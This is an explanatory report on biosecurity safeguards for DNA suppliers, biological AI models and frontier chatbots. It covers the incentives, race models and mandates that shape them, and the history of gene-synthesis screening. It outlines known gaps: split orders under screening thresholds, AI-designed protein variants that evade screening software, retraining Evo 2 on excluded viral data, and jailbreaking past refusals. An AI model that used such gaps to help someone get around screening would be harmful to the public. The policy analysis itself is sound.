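# Biosecurity safeguards in academic and industry labs: incentives, competition and mandates

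## What are biosecurity safeguards, and who has to build them?

A biosecurity safeguard is any measure a lab or company builds in to stop its product or service from being used to make a dangerous biological agent, such as a virus that could start a pandemic. Biosecurity concerns deliberate or unauthorized acts, while biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate research.

Three groups can build these safeguards. Suppliers sell made-to-order DNA and RNA, or benchtop synthesizers that customers use to make DNA or RNA in their own labs. Universities and non-profit institutes build many of the biological AI models, which learn from protein or genome sequences to predict or design new ones. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models, which people ask about biology as well as other subjects.

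Biology gets special treatment because pathogens copy themselves and spread, so a single sale of dangerous DNA or a single harmful answer from an AI model can hurt people far beyond the customer. The genome of SARS-CoV-2 is only about 30,000 bases (DNA or RNA letters) long, yet the virus killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Researchers still dispute how much AI adds to this danger.

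### DNA suppliers and benchtop synthesizers

A customer sends a supplier a sequence as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Scientists can join such fragments into a whole viral genome without ever holding a natural sample of the virus. A team that built poliovirus this way in 2002 spent $300,000, and the same material now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Its authors compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising. An order for DNA reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is. (The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in that conclusion.)

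Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before making anything. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described the procedure in its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). If a university lab orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides, the units of DNA, the order passes through four stages.

1. **Sequence check.** Software takes the order one 200-nucleotide window at a time and finds the closest match in a database of known sequences. It also translates the DNA into protein in all six possible reading frames and compares stretches of 66 amino acids, because different DNA can encode the same protein. If the closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on a US control list, the supplier has found a sequence of concern, unless the same stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism. Only the ranking counts,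 however weak the best match may be. Dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes, and HHS chose this rule to keep down the false alarms that result.

2. **Customer check.** The supplier verifies the identity of every customer and looks for the name on a government list of people and firms under trade restrictions. A sequence of concern triggers a closer look. Staff ask what the lab will do with the material and look for evidence of a real research programme, such as publications, grant numbers, a biosafety officer or an internal approval of the project.

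3. **Decision.** If the answers satisfy the supplier, it makes the gene. If doubts remain, HHS advises it to refuse the order and contact the nearest FBI office's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

4. **Record.** The supplier keeps the sequence, the customer's details, the shipping address and the reasons for its decision for at least three years, and preferably for eight. It also keeps a record of the alarms it dismissed.

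The DNA supplier Elegen says in *Biosecurity Screening* that it sorts every sequence into risk levels using automated analysis and manual review, and checks that every customer is a legitimate researcher.

The 200-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap because a customer could order shorter pieces and join them. HHS therefore advised suppliers to check for overlapping pieces within a customer's orders and to lower the threshold to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Screening also depends on resemblance to known hazards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI protein-design tools produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software did not reliably detect, though revised software did substantially better.

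A lab with a benchtop synthesizer can make a sequence without sending it to an outside company, so the check has to happen inside the machine. HHS asked manufacturers to vet buyers, restrict use to verified accounts, screen each sequence before synthesis, keep a log and report attempts at tampering. It also warned them against storing an unencrypted list of dangerous sequences on the device, since a thief could learn from it which sequences are dangerous.

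Suppliers bear most of the direct cost. Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software exists, but checking the customer takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which the customer check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene order brings in $70 to $210, so a manual check would consume 7 to 20 percent of the revenue from a new customer's first order, though the share falls if the customer returns. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away revenue.

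### Biological AI models

Evo 2 is an example of this second group's work. Researchers from the non-profit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced it in February 2025, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The model was trained on more than 128,000 genomes, and it can estimate whether a mutation is harmful or generate new stretches of DNA. Scientists have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those designs worked in the laboratory.

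One safeguard is to **leave sensitive data out of training**. Evo 2's builders excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans because they expected a model with no examples of such viruses to be bad at predicting or designing them. But the data can be added back later. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on 110 human-infecting viruses, after which it showed a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that escape immunity. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who want predictions about the same viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a shared process for deciding which data are dangerous enough to restrict, while keeping the vast majority of biological data easy to obtain.

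**Managed access** means giving a model, dataset or capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A developer can run the model on its own servers and answer requests from there, or give the model to vetted researchers. At the other extreme, it can release the model with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters. Chan and colleagues treat this choice as the most consequential, since a developer can monitor users, block outputs or withdraw access only if it still controls the model. Managed access takes up the developer's staff time and reduces its number of users. Outside researchers have to apply and wait, and they cannot freely modify the model for their own work.

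**Testing before release** is meant to show whether a model can generate hazardous sequences, predict how severe a disease a pathogen would cause, or help a user get past synthesis screening. Testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might and test it again. The developer can then release the model, restrict it or revise it. Testing takes staff and delays publication. A high score may not reflect dangerous biological skill, because a model can do well on some sequence tests by exploiting simple features such as sequence length.

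**Watermarking** puts a hidden, detectable pattern into the sequences a model generates. A supplier or investigator who later came across such a sequence could recognise it as AI-designed and perhaps trace its origin, but the watermark itself does not prevent anyone from making the design. Watermarking is also the least mature of these measures. Chan and colleagues report that the evidence for two methods, DNAMark and CentralMark, is entirely computational. Nobody has yet settled how well the marks survive alteration, how often they raise false alarms, or whether the marked sequences still work in a cell.

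### Frontier AI models

Chatbot users state their requests in ordinary language, which gives developers information to act on that a string of DNA letters does not. The basic safeguard is **refusal**, which means training the model to decline requests for help with, say, making a pathogen more transmissible. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 frontier models and found a spread of more than 90 percentage points in how consistently they refused dangerous biology questions. A handful refused almost all of them, while most gave a substantive answer to some. Most models also answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and the results indicate that a developer can raise refusals of dangerous questions without blocking biology in general.

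Users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing, a practice known as jailbreaking. Some companies therefore add **classifiers**, separate programs that scan the exchange as it happens and block it when they detect dangerous content. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Anthropic has documented this kind of real-time classification and limits on deployment in high-risk fields. A company that uses classifiers pays for the extra computing and risks losing customers when harmless exchanges are blocked by mistake.

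False alarms affect professionals most. A virologist working on a vaccine may need an answer that a classifier blocks by default. Under managed access, the AI company checks who she is and where she works, then relaxes the restrictions on her account. She gives up some time and privacy, and the company has to run the checks. IFP favours a shared credential that a researcher would earn once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on such a credential.

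### Who pays and who benefits

| Safeguard | Who pays, and how | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence check | Supplier: software, time spent on false alarms | The public |
| Customer check | Supplier: staff time, refused sales. Customer: paperwork, delay | The public |
| Order records | Supplier: storage, data security | Investigators, the public |
| Screening inside benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer: engineering. Lab: restrictions on use | The public |
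| Leaving out sensitive data | Developer: a weaker model. Virologists: poorer predictions | The public |
| Managed access | Developer: vetting, fewer users. Researchers: delay | The public, and the developer if it sells access |
| Testing before release | Developer: staff time, later release | The public, and the developer, which learns about its model |
| Watermarking | Developer: engineering, possible harm to the design | Investigators, the public |
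| Refusals and classifiers | AI company: computing, lost users. Users: blocked questions | The public |

The right-hand column is repetitive because these safeguards involve what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who acts. A supplier that stops a dangerous order protects millions of strangers who don't pay it for the service, and IFP describes the benefits of screening as essentially a positive externality. A supplier that lets the order through may not suffer for it, because without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

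### From voluntary commitment to mandate

Outsiders can push a lab or company towards safeguards with different degrees of force. The weakest form is a **voluntary commitment**, a promise that no law requires and that its maker can drop. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, has a voluntary screening protocol. Its founding members promised to screen every gene order and keep records for at least eight years, according to *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a press release reprinted by Bionity. The 2023 HHS guidance carries a government's authority but is also voluntary.

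A **funding condition** binds only those who accept the funder's money. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that met its screening requirements, according to the HHS preparedness office's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A new policy, NSTM-6, replaced that framework on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. It sets the screening threshold at 50 nucleotides and requires suppliers to keep records for eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Grantees who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The condition affects suppliers only through their customers,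 so a company that sells only to privately funded labs can ignore it.

A **mandate** is a legal duty that binds everyone in a market, regardless of who funds them. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would create one, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by mid-November 2026. Part of the industry wants such a law, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says this support is one reason the idea has gained political momentum.

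The effect of these rules also depends on whether anyone checks compliance. Gammack argues that a regulation without audits or penalties is no better than a voluntary guideline. The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for their own screening, and later tests showed that some who claimed to screen did it poorly. Under NSTM-6, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will itself test the screening software and the suppliers. This is called conformity assessment, a check by a government body or an accredited third party that a product or company meets a standard.

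## Why would a lab that wants safety still leave it out?

A safeguard takes money or time, and a competitor that skips it can charge less or work faster. A lab's managers may therefore drop a safeguard they believe in because they expect to lose business to a rival that drops it first. If every competitor reasons this way, safety practices get worse across the market, which economists call a race to the bottom.

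### Two suppliers and 100 orders

In a hypothetical market, two DNA suppliers share 100 orders. Each order earns a margin of $20 before screening, and screening costs $2 per order. If both suppliers screen, or neither does, they get 50 orders each. If only one skips screening, it delivers sooner and takes 60 orders, leaving 40 for the other.

- Both screen: each earns 50 × $18 = $900.
- Both skip: each earns 50 × $20 = $1,000.
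- Only one skips: it earns 60 × $20 = $1,200, while the supplier that screens earns 40 × $18 = $720.

A supplier gains $300 by skipping screening if its rival screens ($1,200 instead of $900) and $280 if its rival skips ($1,000 instead of $720). Skipping is more profitable either way, so a supplier interested only in profit doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

The suppliers' accounts don't include the harm to everyone else. Suppose each unscreened order carries a one-in-a-billion chance of an outbreak that costs the public $5 billion, and screening removes that risk. Screening then prevents $5 of expected harm per order.

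| | Suppliers' combined profit | Expected public harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both screen | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
| One skips | $1,920 | $300 | $1,620 |
| Both skip | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |

Society does best when both screen and worst when both skip, yet the suppliers' incentives lead to the worst case.

A penalty of more than $300 for skipping screening makes screening the more profitable choice. A supplier that skips alone then keeps less than $900, and one that skips alongside its rival keeps less than $700, when it could have earned $720 by screening. The $300 is an average over all offenders, so if inspectors catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed $3,000.

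Free screening software removes only part of the incentive to skip screening. Of the $300 that a supplier gains by skipping alone, $100 is the saved cost of screening 50 orders and $200 is the margin on ten orders taken from the rival. If screening costs nothing but the delays still drive those ten customers away, the supplier that skips alone earns $1,200 and the one that screens earns $800. If both screen or both skip, each earns $1,000. A supplier therefore still earns $200 more by skipping, whatever its rival does. The incentive disappears only if screening also becomes fast enough that customers stop leaving.

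### Suppliers that care about the harm

On profit alone, these two suppliers would prefer a market where neither screens ($1,000 each) to one where both do ($900 each). Real suppliers may prefer that both screen, because their managers worry about an attack or because a scandal would hurt the whole trade. Suppose each supplier counts a $2 loss for every unscreened order in the market, whoever fills it.

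Both suppliers now prefer a market where everyone screens, because each still gets $900 there and only $1,000 − (100 × $2) = $800 if both skip. But a supplier that skips alone gets $1,200 − (60 × $2) = $1,080, and one that screens alone gets $720 − (60 × $2) = $600. A supplier that screens alone removes only its own share of the danger and also loses customers, so each supplier still does better by skipping whatever its rival does, and both end up skipping.

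This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI companies could face the same problem over safety. They worked at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a company weighs how likely its rival is to cooperate. If that probability is p, the supplier in the example will screen when

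p × $900 + (1 − p) × $600 > p × $1,080 + (1 − p) × $800.

No value of p satisfies this, so trust alone would not get either supplier to screen. Askell and colleagues list four other changes that would help: a larger gain when everyone cooperates (the $900), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the $600), a smaller reward for taking advantage of a cooperative rival (the $1,080), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the $800).

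An expected penalty of $190 for skipping, for instance, cuts the right-hand payoffs to $890 and $610. A supplier will then screen if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to screen. In this range the outcome depends on trust, and it is stable for both suppliers to screen or for both to skip. With a penalty above $200, screening is the better choice whatever a supplier expects its rival to do. That is less than the $300 needed earlier, because a smaller penalty is enough for suppliers that already care about the harm.

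A single-round game may overstate the incentive to cheat, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and one that cheats can expect retaliation later. But retaliation requires knowing who cheated, and a supplier cannot easily see whether its rival screened an order. Askell and colleagues compare attempts at self-regulation in two industries. The programme run by US nuclear power companies has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose sanctions.

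### A race with one winner

DNA suppliers compete for many small orders, while AI developers may be competing for something closer to a single large prize, where coming second is worth much less than coming first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a contest.

In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a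 team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is shortest when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is that the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now adds ε to the chance of disaster, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

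s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams and the enmity between them grow. When µ is larger, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little, so safety rises. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
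| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 percent chance of disaster.

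Two of these patterns have exceptions. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 42 percent rather than 56. If teams know only their own capability, extra competitors can reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

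### Adding luck, time and shared danger

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The paper is about states racing to build a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system, but the mathematics applies to any two rivals. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. With decisiveness at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and at 10 it gives 99 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning.

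Luck also changes the result about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety becomes a public good that each side leaves to the other. This is closer to the situation of DNA suppliers, since an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order, and it does not have to be the market leader.

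Companies can also watch each other and react, which a model with a single decision leaves out. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks. It models two firms developing a technology that could permanently end both firms' profits. Each can stop at any time but cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same is true if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational.

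In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) the same two economists let firms slow down and speed up as they like while safety research advances at its own rate. The outcome depends on how large the danger is compared with the profits:

- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, much like the suppliers facing a $190 penalty.
- When the danger is high, a strategy of always racing no longer holds up, and restraint does.

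Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot reward or punish each other afterwards.

The $300 in the supplier example combines two forces that Gan (2026) separates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. One is the contest for the prize. The other is an externality, since each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to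 4.1 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent starting danger and the 18 months as inputs from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than either number. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent, because each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster. If one lab adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Competition between labs explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent if the starting danger is 25 percent instead of 75.

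One of his results does not apply to biological misuse. In the model, where the danger is losing control of an AI system, labs slow down if they all publish their discoveries at once, because nobody can get ahead. But publishing everything also helps a user who wants to make a pathogen.

### When better safeguards lead to more risk

If competition makes safety expensive, cheaper safety technology can help less than expected, because people sometimes respond to protection by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and seat belts and bicycle helmets are the usual examples. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers an interactive model of how it might work among AI developers.

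The model treats safety and performance as a trade-off. A safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system with less risk or a more powerful system at the old level of risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post by the app's developer, Modeling Cooperation, explains that competition can push companies towards the second option until the whole safety gain is gone. For example, a new classifier might halve the share of dangerous requests that get through. If the company then released a model twice as dangerous in the wrong hands, the expected harm would return to its original level.

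The effect depends on how much performance the company already gives up for safety. A company that gives up some has room to increase performance, so a small improvement in safety may tempt it to do so. A reckless company may already be at the limit of what it can build at a reasonable cost, in which case it cannot convert the improvement into performance and the risk falls. Small advances in safety therefore help most when companies care least about safety. Large advances help in both cases, because they bring even a cautious company to that limit. Total risk can also rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that its builders consider unlikely to hold in practice.

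Subsidies have a similar weakness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety unless they differ a good deal from their competitors.

### Do people and companies behave like the models?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on about 340 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

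The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analyses, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80 percent, other things being equal. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but that evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Both patterns come from exploratory work and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

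The players could harm only themselves, and in the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) the risk also falls on the participant who ignores safety. In biosecurity, however, the victims are mostly strangers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only reason to take precautions is that the winner loses its whole prize in a disaster. A developer that could keep its prize after someone misused its model would do best to take no precautions. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain themselves because a disaster would end their own profits. A supplier whose DNA nobody can trace may expect to stay in business after a disaster, so it would treat the danger as low, and low danger leads to racing. The formal models may therefore be too optimistic about biological safeguards.

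In other ways the models may be too pessimistic. They assume that companies care only about winning or profit, which Askell and colleagues call a kind of worst case, since employees and investors often care about the effects of a company's products. The models also assume a large prize for being first, but companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and sometimes they do better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against deregulation, notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that fades so quickly is worth less. But close rivals are also the most tempted to cut corners, so a short-lived lead does not prove that the models are too pessimistic.

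### Price, speed and priority

DNA suppliers compete on price and delivery time, and Gammack warns that those who skip screening may win the order. He heads a company that screens, so he would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on his rivals, though that does not make him wrong. The two-supplier example fits this market well, but its result depends heavily on how many customers switch, and estimating that requires evidence about how suppliers behave.

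The race models were designed for frontier AI companies, which compete on speed and capability. The models apply best to safeguards that take development time or computing power, such as testing before release. Refusals and classifiers may barely slow development, but the users they drive away can go to a rival, much as a DNA supplier's customers can. Refusal rates varied widely in the BioTIER tests, which suggests that companies have not all settled at the same low level.

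Academic builders of biological AI models compete to publish first and to be cited. Credit for a discovery goes mainly to whoever publishes first, so a lab that delays publication to test its model can lose that credit to another lab. Citations depend on how many other researchers use the model, so restricting access or leaving out data can reduce them. A university lab usually sells little, so a fine based on revenue would have little effect on it, but a condition on its next grant could matter a great deal.

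### When competition rewards safety

Competition often makes products safer. Car makers advertise their brakes, and an airline with a record of crashes would lose passengers. Askell and colleagues say that for this to happen, companies must know how safe their products are, buyers must be able to find out and care enough to pay for safety, and an unsafe product must hurt its maker through lost sales, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or regulation. They ask why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that law and market pressure make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

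Biosecurity safeguards meet few of these conditions. Good brakes protect the driver as well as pedestrians, but synthesis screening gives the customer's lab almost no protection of its own. Customers notice when screening delays an order, but not when it prevents an attack. Chatbot users likewise notice when a classifier blocks a harmless question. Suppliers may not know how well their screening works either, because real attempts to order dangerous DNA are rare.

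A fairly small change in what buyers want could still be enough to make screening more profitable. In the original example, screening costs $2 per order and skipping it carries no penalty. If some customers prefer a supplier that screens, and a supplier that screens alone attracts 56 of the 100 orders, it earns 56 × $18 = $1,008, compared with $1,000 if it skips alongside its rival. A supplier that skips alone gets the other 44 orders and earns $880, compared with $900 if it screens too. A shift of only six orders from an even split therefore makes screening more profitable whatever the rival does. A funding condition on buyers' grants can also move those orders, even if the buyers don't care about biosecurity themselves.

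## Do DNA suppliers screen orders without being made to?

Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, and some started more than twenty years ago. Blue Heron Biotech, a US supplier that opened in 1999, was one of the first to check its orders for dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that after the anthrax letters of 2001, the company became the test site for Blackwatch, a program that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens and toxins subject to US controls. DNA suppliers therefore have a much longer voluntary record than AI developers, and that record can help test whether competition stops companies from adding safeguards.

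### How the consortium began

In June 2006 a reporter from the British newspaper *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome, which a supplier sent to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters of a 185,000-letter genome, and scientists had advised the reporter on minimizing the hazard. Epstein and colleagues think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that a real misuse would damage the whole industry's reputation.

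That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a first association. They wanted to prevent misuse, and also to influence regulation before anything bad happened. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the strain in the vaccine, and suppliers worried that an innocent order could involve them in a felony. The association relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

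Five German suppliers had set up a second association, which drafted a code of conduct requiring an expert to examine any worrying match. In mid-2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a lower standard to save money on experts' time. Software would compare each order with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which the two companies would keep updating, and no person would look at the result. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and by September the two had withdrawn the proposal, although no law prohibited it.

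In November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol has five parts:

- **Sequences.** Members compare every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public databank. An expert reviews each worrying match and accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it.
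- **Customers.** Members establish who the customer is, and take extra steps if the order contains genes from the most tightly controlled pathogens.
- **Records.** Members keep records of screening, customers and orders for at least eight years.
- **Refusal and reporting.** Members may refuse any order and may alert the authorities.
- **Legal compliance.** Members follow the laws on making, holding and exporting such material.

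The US government published its first draft guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. The guidance listed warning signs in customers' behaviour, but its screening standard was less strict than the consortium's in one respect. Software needed to consider only the closest match, while consortium members had a person assess the full list of matches, Gerhard explains in *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Some suppliers complained that the government had set a lower standard than their own. Even so, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US genomics institute, found that voluntary compliance was widespread.

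The consortium has tightened its protocol since then. In 2017 members agreed to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate research labs. A 2020 revision recommended screening mixtures of short DNA strands. Under the 2024 version, resellers face restrictions on buying regulated pathogen DNA unless they identify the final users.

Screening was never entirely voluntary, however. Beal and Alexanian (2025) report in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that suppliers in more than 50 countries need some form of screening to comply with export controls. A company that doesn't check its orders may unknowingly ship a controlled sequence abroad and face a penalty. But the penalty is for the illegal shipment, so a supplier can skip screening for years without being penalized if it receives no such order or nobody notices the shipment.

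### How much of the market screens?

The consortium's five founders said in the press release announcing it that they represented about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. By April 2022 the consortium had 23 members and still estimated its share at about 80 percent, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a separate US non-profit.

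Oddly, the 80 percent figure stayed the same while the consortium's membership more than quadrupled. New companies may have taken business from the founders as fast as the consortium recruited members, or perhaps nobody measured the share again. EBRC says the true percentage of DNA that is screened is unknown. Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, also found no hard evidence for the figure, though they considered it reasonable because the consortium included the ten largest suppliers. People also use the figure to mean different things, sometimes capacity and sometimes the share of orders that suppliers screen.

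The share of companies that screen matters as well as their share of capacity, because an attacker can order from a small supplier. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, of which about 66 (33 percent) are in China, 50 (25 percent) in the United States and 22 (11 percent) in the European Union. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, and Beal and Alexanian count 19 organisations that publicly attested to meeting the 2024 US framework. The two lists overlap, and some consortium members don't make genes, so on these figures no more than about a fifth of suppliers had publicly committed to screening. Others may screen without announcing it, so there is no reliable count of those that don't.

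IFP reports a model in which an attacker looks for a supplier that will fill an order and can try again after a refusal. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent made little difference, because the attacker could still easily find one that didn't. The benefit grew quickly only after the share passed 50 to 60 percent. An attacker could therefore still have many suppliers to choose from even if the companies that screen make most of the world's synthetic DNA.

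By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Hopkins and her co-author Ishan Mehta. Williams and Kane describe an exception, a large supplier that the consortium was trying to recruit in 2023. It had stayed out because its margins were thin and it considered a screening programme too expensive to build and staff.

A supplier's location is also a poor guide to whether it screens orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* reports that some US companies and many foreign ones skip screening to cut costs. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes European practice as largely voluntary and uneven. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers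 in low- and middle-income countries have no explicit duty to screen. China has no national screening policy, yet two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the consortium.

Independent tests, several of them confidential, indicate that screening across the industry is still too weak to stop a determined buyer. However, critics have disputed the methods of a prominent 2025 study.

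### What does screening cost?

The routine check on a new customer is the only part with a published price. IFP's figures for that check can be set against its range of $70 to $210 for a typical gene order:

| Method | Cost per customer | Share of one $210 order | Share of one $70 order | Share of ten $70 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $14.04 | 6.7% | 20% | 2.0% |
| AI-assisted | $1.18 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
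| AI alone, gathering information only | $0.20 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Profit margins matter more than prices here, but there is no good public figure for them. Suppose a supplier makes a 10 percent profit on a new customer's first order of $100. A manual check would cost more than that $10, while the AI-assisted check would cost about an eighth of it. A supplier whose customers come back every month can absorb either cost, but one with many one-time buyers would find the manual check much harder to afford.

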